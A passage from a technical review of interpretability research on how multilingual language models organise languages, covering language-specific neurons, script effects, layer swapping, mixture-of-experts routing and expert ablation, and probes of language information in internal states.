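| selected by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Removing the entropy-selected neurons did not lower the Vietnamese score. Removing those selected by contribution lowered it below the 25% expected from guessing, but also lowered the English score by over 10 points. Le and Li call such neurons selective but not exclusive. The three languages had different tests, so comparisons between them are rough. Multiple-choice tests also require very little writing in the language, which may be why the results did not show the damage that Tang and colleagues saw in full answers.

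*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to counting a neuron as active only when its value is above zero. Many current models use an activation function that also produces small negative values, and these can differ between languages too. The paper therefore compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages:

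S(j, k) = ∫ min(pⱼ(v), pₖ(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The overlap S is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and keeps the neuron if every pair of languages, one from each group, has a low overlap. It then assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group.

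In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found English neurons that the entropy method had missed. Replacing their activations with their averages over other languages raised the error on English by 1.47 nats, whereas ablating the entropy method's English neurons caused no measurable damage. About two thirds of the new neurons had a negative average activation on English text. In steering tests, adjusting these negative-average neurons switched the output from English to another language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for English neurons with positive averages. The default language may therefore have more neurons of its own than earlier ablations suggested, but some of them have low activations while the model processes English.

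A language's neurons also matter less for understanding than for predicting text. On a reading test, the intervention lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points on average from a baseline of 47%, a loss of about 22% of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy in the other languages did not change. If these neurons made up a language's entire module, most of the ability to read that language would lie outside the module. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 points in the others.

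### Languages or scripts

The same paper classified 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese as shared with other languages, mainly Japanese. Intervening on 232 Chinese–Japanese neurons raised the error by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that about a quarter of the neurons they identified for Chinese and Japanese were the same, and suspected that the languages' shared characters were the reason.

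This casts doubt on the very clean Chinese result in Mistral-7B. Armstrong and colleagues compared Chinese with English, Spanish and code, but not with Japanese, which also uses Chinese characters. A neuron that responds to those characters would seem specific to Chinese in that comparison, just as the antonym unit in the six-unit network seemed specific to English when the French antonym prompt was missing.

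Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated language from script by converting text such as Hindi into Latin letters while keeping the words and their order the same. If the selected neurons represented Hindi as a language, the two versions should have yielded similar sets of neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two sets were almost disjoint. Across languages, the overlap between native and romanised text was typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose only to about 0.3 in the middle layers. Overlap with English was close to zero.

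Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. The neurons therefore seem to respond to characters and word fragments more than to grammar. Larger models gave similar results even though they could translate romanised text fairly well, so a failure to understand romanised text does not fully explain the results.

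The input-domain criterion can accommodate this, since a script is also a kind of input. But a researcher who labels the resulting module "Hindi" will be wrong about what it covers. The result also doesn't show that the middle layers process the two scripts separately, because Verma and colleagues compared only neurons that the entropy method had selected, which leaves out any that serve every script equally.

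Selecting neurons by function gives different results. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) looked for neurons that help a model match a verb to its subject. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had if the subject were plural instead of singular, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the plural verb. In XGLM, a text generator, the most influential neurons overlapped significantly across English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words, they mostly did not, so a multilingual model does not automatically share these neurons across languages.

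### Subnetworks and the training data behind them

Single neurons may be too small a unit to study, since a model's processing of a language could depend on a combination of parts, none of which is strongly specific to that language. In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) looked for such combinations among the attention heads of XLM-R, an older multilingual model that they trained to classify sentences.

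For each language, they gave every head a switch ξ that is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. They estimated each head's importance on text in that language as the average size of ∂L/∂ξ, the sensitivity of the model's error L to the switch. They then removed the least important 10% of heads and estimated importance again, repeating both steps until the model kept only 95% of its original performance. The remaining heads formed the language's subnetwork.

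To test whether a subnetwork was specialised, they identified the training examples that had shaped its answers. They compared the gradient of the error on a training example with the gradient on a test example. If the two point in similar directions, training on the first example also reduces the error on the second. For each test example, they added up each training example's similarity over the stages of training and listed the 100 with the highest totals. They considered a German subnetwork specialised if more of these 100 were German when the model used only that subnetwork than when it used all its heads.

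This approach suits the question because the researchers had trained the full model on five languages together, without encouraging any division. Most subnetworks relied more on their own language than the full model did, by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random sets of heads, tested for German, showed no such increase. So some modest specialisation arises without encouragement. On product reviews, the German share of the most helpful examples rose from 33% to 35% with the German subnetwork, while the English share rose from 17% to 24%. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence implies another, the German and Russian subnetworks contained exactly the same heads as the English one.

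Choenni and colleagues then restricted training in each language to its subnetwork. Some subnetworks became less specialised, and accuracy on a yes-or-no paraphrase task rose from 74.8% to 78.4%. Random subnetworks trained the same way became extremely specialised (for English, 97% of the most helpful examples were English), but their accuracy averaged only about 56%. Greater specialisation generally went with lower accuracy, so a strict division by language is possible but seems to discard useful sharing.

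### Swapping layers between two models

*Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues, 2024) exchanges layers between two kinds of model instead of removing parts. Both are trained from the same 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, one on mathematics problems in English and the other on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with no mathematics. The combined model takes its first three to five layers and up to two of its last layers from the instruction model, and most of the rest from the mathematics model. One or two layers at each boundary may be averages of both, but averaging made no significant difference.

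The table gives average accuracy on school mathematics problems in the target language. The swap uses the default settings. "Weights averaged" means the best result from averaging all the weights of the two models.

| Language | Original | Language model | Mathematics model | Weights averaged | Layers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
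| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 38.5% |

The combined model beat both of the models it was built from in Swahili and Telugu. It needed better settings to do so in Bengali, and in Japanese it stayed below the mathematics model on average even with the best settings. Bandarkar and colleagues note that their Japanese models had learned little from the extra training, so there was little to gain from their layers.

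The swap discards what the mathematics model learned in its outer layers and what the language model learned in its middle layers. If either improvement depended on the discarded layers, the combined model should lose it. The Swahili and Telugu models kept both, so the improvements in language and mathematics must be largely in different layers. Bandarkar and colleagues had also tested this directly for mathematics. When they reset the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models to their original values, the gain in mathematics remained.

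Language training also changed much the same layers for every language. It mostly altered the attention weights in the first and last few layers, whereas mathematics training mostly altered the second half of the network. At this coarse scale, one region handles languages and another solves problems, as the subtask criterion would suggest. The outer layers could still contain separate Swahili and Telugu modules, since swapping whole layers can't distinguish the neurons inside them.

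However, a successful merger alone doesn't prove that skills have separate locations. In *MERGE³* (2025), models that combined the weights of a mathematics model and a language model throughout the network also outperformed both original models, by 10 to 20%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) offers another explanation for why swapping works so smoothly: short additional training makes small changes that combine almost additively, so layers from two separately trained models can still work together.

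Their reversed experiment is therefore better evidence about location. Averaged over four models, English mathematics accuracy was 78.4% before training and 80.1% after training every layer. It was nearly 80% after training with the outer layers frozen, but only 78.2% with the middle layers frozen. These differences are small but consistent with the original swaps. On Swahili, Bengali and Telugu problems, layer swapping raised average accuracy from 19.0% to 21.5%, compared with 20.4% for a single model trained on both kinds of data.

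### Changes made in one language

If several languages use the same parts of a model for a task, training those parts in one language should affect the others. The mathematics models can be used to test this because all their additional training was in English. Average accuracy rose by 10.2 points in English, 9.1 in both Bengali and Japanese, 8.1 in Telugu and 4.7 in Swahili. An improvement confined to an English module would not have produced these gains in the other languages.

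The Telugu results also show the two kinds of skill combining. Training on general Telugu without mathematics raised the score from 12.0% to 20.0%, almost exactly as much as training on English mathematics did. Apparently the model could already solve some of the problems but failed to read or answer them properly in Telugu.

The transfer may still include habits that help on any test, such as working step by step. Bandarkar and colleagues also chose their mathematics models partly by their average scores across languages. Editing or removing a single fact in one language would be a cleaner test, because a general improvement couldn't explain a change to that particular answer in another language. Transfer also depends on how much the model has left to learn. Bandarkar and Peng's four models had already been trained extensively on mathematics, and further mathematics training in English added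 1.7 points in English but only 0.6 on average in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

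## Routing and ablating experts in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers who look for modules in a dense model have to decide which neurons belong together, and different selection methods produce different groupings. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided, because its designers replace the feed-forward block in each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

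The router is a matrix W that turns the vector h at a position into one score per expert. Only the K experts with the highest scores process the token:

z = Wh

m = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), over the K selected experts

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and m is what the layer adds to the residual stream. In many models, the weights gᵢ are the softmax of the selected scores. If K is 2 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the weights are about 0.62 and 0.38. Experts that are not selected do no computation on the token, so a researcher can switch an expert off by lowering its score until the router never selects it.

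Experts are convenient candidates for modules because their boundaries are fixed, the router's choices show exactly when they are used, and they are easy to remove. Routing also provides some of the evidence that patching did not, since a French token and a German token sent to the same expert pass through the same feed-forward weights.

However, designers divide the block to save computation, not to separate functions. Training usually penalizes the model for using some experts much more than others, and this load-balancing penalty may spread one function over several experts. Each expert also contains many neurons, so the imaginary French neuron and German neuron could both be in the same expert.

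### The same sentences in thirteen languages

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, recorded which experts four models used for the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel translations on many topics. Because the tokens of a sentence don't line up with those of its translation, the researchers averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens in each version to get a distribution q over the experts in each layer.

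They then measured the routing divergence between the English version and its translation. Their formula is equivalent to

D = (H(q̄) − H̄) / (log E − H̄)

Here q̄ is the average of the two distributions, H(q̄) is its entropy, H̄ is the average of their separate entropies, and E is the number of experts in the layer. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The denominator approximates the largest value the divergence could have at those entropies. Bandarkar and colleagues needed this correction because routing becomes more concentrated in later layers, which affects the raw divergence.

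Suppose a layer has four experts and an English sentence uses the first two equally. If the French translation uses the other two equally, H̄ is 1 bit, H(q̄) is 2 bits and log E is 2 bits, so D = 1. If the translation uses the first and third experts equally, H(q̄) is 1.5 bits and D = 0.5. If it uses the first two equally, D = 0.

The divergence was generally high in the first and last layers and much lower in between, which gives a U-shaped curve across depth.

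| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Used per token | Pattern across depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | clear U-shape in every language |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | clear U-shape, highest in the first layers |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 | U-shape only without the first two layers |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | U-shape in French and Chinese, not in most other languages |

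OLMoE is an exception because its developers trained it for English, and it handles most other languages poorly. Phi-3.5-MoE is an exception because it sends every language to the same few experts in its first layer, which Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain. This second case is a warning that low divergence can have causes other than shared meaning.

Languages that a model reads more accurately are also routed more like English in the middle layers. In OLMoE, divergence from English routing had a correlation of −0.80 to −0.95 with reading accuracy in every middle layer, while in GPT-OSS the correlation was −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, on which the models' reading scores were near chance, divergence stayed high in all layers. So a model does not automatically route every language to the shared experts. Related languages, such as Bengali and Assamese, were still routed more similarly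 than unrelated ones, even in the middle layers.

English texts about mathematics and medicine showed the opposite pattern, though more weakly. Their routing differed most from that of general English text in the middle layers. These texts were instructions with answers, so some of the difference may come from their format. Even so, routing in the middle layers seems to depend more on what a text is about or what it requires than on its language.

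How much does this add to the evidence from internal states? Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router is a linear map, so similar vectors must receive similar scores. In its simplest form, the argument is the inequality

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

They proved a tighter version and confirmed the relationship in five models. If translations have similar states in the middle layers, as Wu and colleagues found in BLOOM, we should expect similar routing. The routing results therefore don't independently confirm shared representations, though they do show that the similar states pass through the same weights.

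Inferring similar vectors from similar scores is less safe, because very different vectors can also receive similar scores. Wang and colleagues found that deeper layers can use nearly the same experts for prompts on unrelated subjects. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues' overlap test, the divergence measure has no baseline from unrelated sentences. The mathematical and medical texts partly fill this gap, since the layers that route translations alike do not route all text alike.

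### Language experts and task experts

Similar routing on average could still conceal a few experts devoted to one language. To find them, Bandarkar and colleagues compared how often the router selected each expert on two sets of text:

Δ = share of tokens in the test set − share of tokens in the baseline set

An expert that processes 45% of Swahili tokens and 10% of English tokens has Δ = 0.35, the difference between the two proportions. An expert counted as multilingual if Δ exceeded a threshold for at least one non-English language compared with English. It counted as a mathematics or medicine expert if Δ exceeded the threshold for text on that subject compared with general English text.

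At a threshold of 0.3, no expert in any of the four models was both multilingual and specialised in mathematics or medicine. This resembles the six-unit network, in which no unit had both a language difference and an operation difference. The multilingual experts were rarer in the middle layers and had weaker preferences there.

In GPT-OSS, however, zero overlap could easily arise by chance. The model has 24 × 32 = 768 experts, of which 63 were multilingual and nine specialised in mathematics. If the nine were chosen at random, we would expect 9 × 63/768 ≈ 0.7 of them to be multilingual, and almost half of such selections would include none. The agreement across four models and two subjects is stronger evidence than the result from any one model. The high threshold also excludes experts with a mild preference for both a language and a subject.

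Interventions are a better test of what these experts do. Bandarkar and colleagues could suppress many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, without much loss of performance. Performance dropped sharply when they suppressed multilingual experts in the early and late layers or task experts in the middle layers. Predicting the damage therefore required knowing an expert's depth as well as the type of input most often routed to it.

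They then steered routing toward the English mathematics experts on problems in other languages. Depending on the model, they either raised each expert's score by half the standard deviation of all scores in the layer, or raised it to the maximum so that the router would select that expert. They changed between nine and 22 experts per model, all in the middle layers, and did the same for medicine. The table gives average accuracy over ten non-English languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine.

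| Model | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, steered | Medicine, original | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

Forcing Swahili text through these experts raised GPT-OSS's Swahili score from 52.4% to 62.0%. If the experts belonged to an English module, the intervention should have lowered the score or had no effect. Accuracy on mathematics in English fell slightly in all three models, so the intervention did not simply make them better at mathematics. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers lowered performance.

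The gains are still small and uneven. Qwen3's accuracy in Thai fell from 84.8% to 80.4%. The researchers also tuned the threshold and strength for each model. *RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of steering to three older models, and average accuracy over three tasks and six languages rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

Deng and colleagues got larger gains by changing the routing during training. They took problems that a model solved in English but not in another language, and penalised differences in how the two versions were routed to task experts in the middle layers. This raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. When they aligned the routing in every layer of one model instead of only the middle ones, most of the gain disappeared. Accuracy in Japanese also improved, though by less, when its routing was aligned to Chinese,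 Spanish or French instead of English.

They compared the sets of experts selected by the two criteria. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts per layer, they picked the eight experts in each middle layer whose use rose most on correctly solved mathematics problems compared with general text. They measured overlap between sets with the same ratio that Lindsey and colleagues used for features.

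| Sets compared | Average overlap | Roughly, of eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same task (mathematics), different languages | 0.458 | five in common |
| Same language (English), different tasks | 0.054 | fewer than one in common |
| Random sets | 0.071 | one in common |

By this measure, expert selection depends much more on the task than on the language. This is probably a favourable case for sharing, since worked solutions contain the same digits and equations in every language, and Deng and colleagues chose the middle layers because routing there was already similar across languages. The shared mathematics experts also received only about 18% of the total routing weight, so most of the computation took place in experts that this comparison did not cover.

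The same models can still contain language-specific parts. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) argues that low-resource languages, those with little training text, have their own expert subnetworks. Its method trains selected language-specific and shared experts and freezes the rest of the model. In Deng and colleagues' tests, this method also beat ordinary fine-tuning, but by less than aligning the routing did.

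### Removing language experts at different depths

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested what the language-specific experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B contribute. For each of ten languages, they took the 15 most frequently used experts in each layer. They called one of these exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text. An expert with no preference would get 10% of its use from each language. Under this rule, even an expert that serves only three languages, all equally, counts as shared.

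The number of exclusive experts followed the same U-shape as routing divergence. Chen and colleagues then switched off a language's exclusive experts in five layers at a time and gave the model mathematics problems in that language. The table shows averages over eight languages.

| Layers affected | Correct answers | Responses in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| first five | 73.1% | 92.0% |
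| five in the middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| last five | 78.4% | 56.9% |

With its early Bengali experts removed, the model still answered in Bengali but often misread the problem, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 53.6%. Removing the late Bengali experts lowered accuracy by only 12.4 points, but the share of responses in Bengali fell from 97.6% to 24.8%. This is close to a double dissociation between reading a language and writing it. Scoring the answer and its language separately makes it possible to tell detectors from writers here, which ablation could not do in the six-unit network.

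For French, removing the late experts raised accuracy slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, but cut the share of responses in French from 88.0% to 3.6%. These experts may therefore have little to do with solving the problem. For English, removing the exclusive experts made almost no difference at any depth, as one would expect if English is the default output.

Chen and colleagues also treat the small effect of removing experts from the middle layers as causal evidence that those layers are language-agnostic. But those layers had few exclusive experts to remove, so less damage was almost inevitable. The scarcity of exclusive experts is better evidence for the claim. The middle-layer removals also had a larger effect on Swahili, lowering accuracy from 54.8% to 48.0%.

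Chen and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, in which they raised the scores of shared experts in layers 10 to 39 and gave more weight to those used most in English. This raised average accuracy across six languages by 1.9 points on another mathematics test. Favouring the experts used most in Chinese raised it by 0.7 points. Steering in the early or late layers lowered accuracy, as it had in Bandarkar and colleagues' experiments. The two studies' results agree on where sharing occurs, but Chen and colleagues examined only one model, which the earlier study had also used.

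### Six groups of experts in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) found much less modularity when they ablated experts in Command A+, an open-weights model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. In each layer, the router selects eight of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert is always active. They ran labelled text through the model to form six families of 16 experts, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They fixed the families and their predicted roles before removing any experts, so they could not redraw a family to fit the results.

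A family counted as a module if removing it harmed its own category more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the greatest harm to any other category was at most a third of the harm to its own. Languages were compared only with other languages, and the other three categories only with one another. A stricter version of the rule used 95% confidence intervals to keep a family from passing because of a lucky estimate.

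The table gives the increase in prediction error, in nats. The upper limit for random removal is two standard deviations above the average of about ten random draws.

| Family removed | Own category | Upper limit for random removal | Worst effect elsewhere | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | passes | passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | passes by 0.002 | fails |
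| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fails | fails |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | passes | fails |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fails by 0.009 | fails |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | fails | fails |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule. An increase of 1.80 nats means the model's probability for the correct Arabic token fell by a factor of about six. A version of the model with higher numerical precision gave almost the same result, 1.81 nats.

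The other conclusions depended on how the researchers measured damage. Spanish looked selective on FLORES sentences but not on Wikipedia articles. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. These tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the losses are about four and nine answers. Removing the code family did not affect the accuracy of programs the model wrote, but it raised the prediction error by 1.29 nats on the text of programming problems and by 0.62 nats on mathematics problems. The model evidently uses some of the same experts for mathematics, code and general reasoning.

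Salomone and colleagues conclude that most apparent modularity disappears when measured carefully. However, two features of their test make modules harder to find. The first is that their selectivity rule uses raw damage, whereas Armstrong and colleagues subtract the effect of random removal. Removing the Spanish family raised the error on Arabic by 0.43 nats, which is within the range for removing 16 random experts, so the damage that disqualified the Spanish family may be mostly the effect of removing any 16 experts.

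The other problem is that each family appears to be a set of 16 expert numbers, the same in every layer. The researchers masked the chosen experts "at every MoE layer", and they list the two experts common to the Spanish and Arabic families only as numbers 30 and 86. But each layer has its own experts with their own weights, and the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in layer 5 is no more closely related to expert 30 in layer 20 than to any other expert there.

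Removing one family would switch off up to 16 experts in each of 32 layers, or 512 separate networks. Suppose expert 30 in the last layer is used to produce Arabic, while expert 30 in layer 16 is used for arithmetic in every language. Masking expert 30 in every layer would remove both, and the damage to arithmetic would wrongly make the Arabic expert look entangled with it. Choosing the experts separately in each layer would avoid this, and might make some of the failed families look more modular.

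Pooling can't fully explain the weak separation in Command A+, because the same routing analysis found a clear separation in Qwen3. In Qwen3, the overlap between expert sets was 0.60 for pairs of languages and 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so that model may really be less divided. But this check compared only routing, so it doesn't show that the ablation test would detect a module in Qwen3.

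The experiment also can't isolate the middle layers, because it masks experts at all depths at once. The Arabic damage could come entirely from experts that process Arabic input in the early layers and produce Arabic output in the late ones, as in Chen and colleagues' results. The Arabic family is good evidence for a language module somewhere in the model, but it is compatible with shared middle layers. It may instead be a module for the Arabic script, since the test included no other language written in that script.

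### Broad domains or narrow operations

One reason mathematics and code are entangled may be that experts' roles are narrower than either domain. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that most experts perform narrow operations rather than handle broad domains. They examined experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added the most to the residual stream, measured by the size of its weighted output gᵢEᵢ(h). A language model then proposed a one-sentence description of the expert's role.

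Another language model then used the description to sort twenty new passages into ten on which the expert was highly active and ten on which other experts were highly active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematical documents. Another completes the names of chemicals from fragments such as "-amine". Some experts are closer to subject specialists, including one that mostly handles patents and legal documents.

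Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts to check that the descriptions also predicted effects on the output. For example, an expert for idioms should be active on the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". The expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. In 80% of cases, the router didn't select the expert at all on sentences written for other experts.

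They also measured two kinds of specialisation that match this report's distinction quite well. Routing specialisation concerns the tokens an expert receives, while functional specialisation concerns the tokens whose scores its output raises. For both, they sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups of similar tokens and calculated how far each expert's distribution over the groups differed from the average for its layer.

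An example with invented numbers shows why the number of groups matters. Suppose a layer promotes words about bees, cows, contracts and taxes equally often. One expert promotes only words about bees and cows, equally often, and another promotes only words about bees. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences in bits.

| Expert promotes | Score with two groups (animals, law) | Score with four groups |
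|---|---|---|
| bees and cows | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| bees only | 0.31 | 0.55 |

The broad specialist scores the same at both levels, whereas the narrow one scores higher with more groups. Splitting the broad groups can hardly lower the score, because any difference between them remains, so the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that it occurs.

In OLMoE, functional specialisation rose sharply in the late layers, and scores were far higher with 5,000 groups than with ten. Routing specialisation rose early in the network and again in the middle layers. Many late experts thus seem to receive fairly general text and make a precise change to the output. Defining such an expert by its input domain would capture the mixture of texts it receives but not its effect on the output.

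This account would explain why a family for all of mathematics is difficult to remove cleanly. Mathematical text shares brackets, number words, logical connectives and much else with other text. However, functional specialisation is only a rough measure of a subtask, because it relies on the logit lens and has that method's weaknesses, especially in early layers. Herbst and colleagues also labelled the experts using mostly English text, so their results don't show whether an expert performs the same operation in several languages.

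### Training a model to have topic modules

The organisation of experts also depends on how developers train the model. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained two models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. In the standard one, each token could use any of the 127 selectable experts in a layer. In the other, called EMO, all tokens in a document had to share a smaller pool. For each document, the router's average probabilities determined the pool:

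pool = the d experts with the highest average probability over the document

Each token then used its eight best experts from the pool. The researchers varied d at random from document to document so that the finished model would work with pools of any size. They provided no topic labels and relied instead on the fact that the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject.

Standard load balancing would have worked against this rule because it evens out expert use within a small batch, which spreads a single document's tokens across different experts. The researchers therefore balanced use over many more documents at once, so that different documents could use different experts while each document kept to its own pool.

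To test whether the resulting groups worked as modules, they kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and deleted the rest.

| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Grouping tokens by their routing gave a similar contrast. The groups in EMO corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, while those in the standard model corresponded to prepositions, definite articles and proper names. For most pairs of web-page categories, the similarity in expert use was below 0.4 in EMO and above 0.6 in the standard model. The full models did about equally well on most tests, although EMO was somewhat worse at school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%) and at tasks that required writing an answer.

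The input-domain criterion, with subjects as the domains, describes EMO much better than it describes the standard model. The two models have the same architecture and data, so the difference comes entirely from training. Most documents are also in a single language, so a shared pool might encourage separate experts for each language, even in the middle layers. EMO's evaluations were in English, so whether this happens is an open question.

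## How much language information remains, and how training shapes it

Experiments on experts show which parts of a model process a token, but the vector passed between them may still depend on the token's language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found language information in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They present this as a challenge to the view that the middle layers are language-agnostic. How strongly the finding counts against that view depends on what their tests can detect.

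### Recognising a language from internal states

Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament (the Europarl corpus), each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At each of the model's 16 layers, they averaged the token vectors of each sentence, then averaged the results over all sentences in a language to get that language's centre. If a layer kept only content, the three versions of a sentence should be about equally far from each centre. Instead, at layers 1, 8 and 16, over 98% of the sentences in each language lay nearest their own language's centre. The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2 rather than in the middle layers. For transcripts of TED talks, the figure was at least 92% throughout.

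They also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the same kind of vector. Its average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.91 at layer 1 and 0.88 at layers 8 and 16. Some of this success comes from the writing system. Thai, the only language in the set written in the Thai script, scored almost 1, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.75. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* mentions a common concern that such methods may confuse language with script, tokenization or subject matter. The classifier can't use script to separate Spanish from Portuguese, but it might use vocabulary, since the residual stream can carry traces of the original tokens through many layers.

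Sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese help to separate words from language. One of the 70 that Martins and Dunn collected is "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They conclude that the model leans towards Spanish on such sentences, but the lean varies greatly between layers. The Spanish centre was nearer for 83% of the sentences at layer 4 and 99% at layer 11, but the Portuguese centre was nearer for 77% at layer 8. At layer 15, every test sentence was nearest the French centre, including those with clearly Spanish or Portuguese context. In some layers, centres computed from parliamentary debates are evidently a poor reference for short news sentences.

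In their next, more informative experiment, they put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before an ambiguous one and measured only the ambiguous sentence's vectors. These vectors shifted with the language of the context, much less in the first and last layers than in between. The ambiguous sentence had the same tokens each time, so the middle layers must carry some information about the surrounding language, not just traces of the sentence's own words.

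### A constant offset

The nearest-centre test and the classifier are both probes. They show that an outside observer can work out the language from a state, but not how much of the state depends on language or whether later layers use that information.

Suppose a state has only two coordinates, the first for language and the second for content. The language coordinate is always −1 for Spanish and 1 for Portuguese. Three sentences have the following states.

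| Sentence | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −6) | (1, −6) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 6) | (1, 6) |

The Spanish centre is (−1, 0) and the Portuguese centre is (1, 0). Spanish sentence C is 6 units from its own centre and √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3 units from the other. All six states are nearest their own language's centre, so a probe can identify the language perfectly. Yet each sentence has the same content coordinate in both languages. Each state is only 2 units from its translation but at least 6 units from any other sentence in its own language. Language accounts for 4% of the variance (1 out of 25). A neuron with the activation max(0, content) has the value 6 for sentence C in both languages, so it is language-agnostic even though the probe is always right.

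The same reasoning works in more dimensions. Let cᵢ be the content of sentence i, oₗ the offset of language l, and μₘ the centre of language m. If the offsets are perpendicular to the content, then

‖cᵢ + oₗ − μₘ‖² = ‖cᵢ − c̄‖² + ‖oₗ − oₘ‖²

where c̄ is the average content. The first term is the same for every centre, so it has no effect on which one is nearest. The second is zero only for the sentence's own language. Without noise, even a tiny offset gives 100% accuracy. (The test actually used cosine distance on standardised vectors, for which the same conclusion holds.) Martins and Dunn conclude that language dominates content in every layer, but a comparison that cancels out the content can't show that.

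The middle layers must carry some language information. If a model answers French prompts in French, a signal that the prompt is French must reach the last layers, and the residual stream is the only route there. Similarly, in the six-unit network, the detectors had to send a signal to the writers, even though the antonym unit did the same job in both languages.

The probing results therefore refute the claim that the middle layers carry no language information. They are consistent with the claim that these layers do largely the same work with the same parts in different languages, for which the evidence comes from feature swaps, neuron tracing and expert routing. Martins and Dunn accept that language-agnostic concepts may coexist with language identity and suggest describing layers by how strongly they express a language. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual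 LLMs* (2025) also reports that models establish language identity in very early layers and preserve it in later ones.

### Removing the language directions

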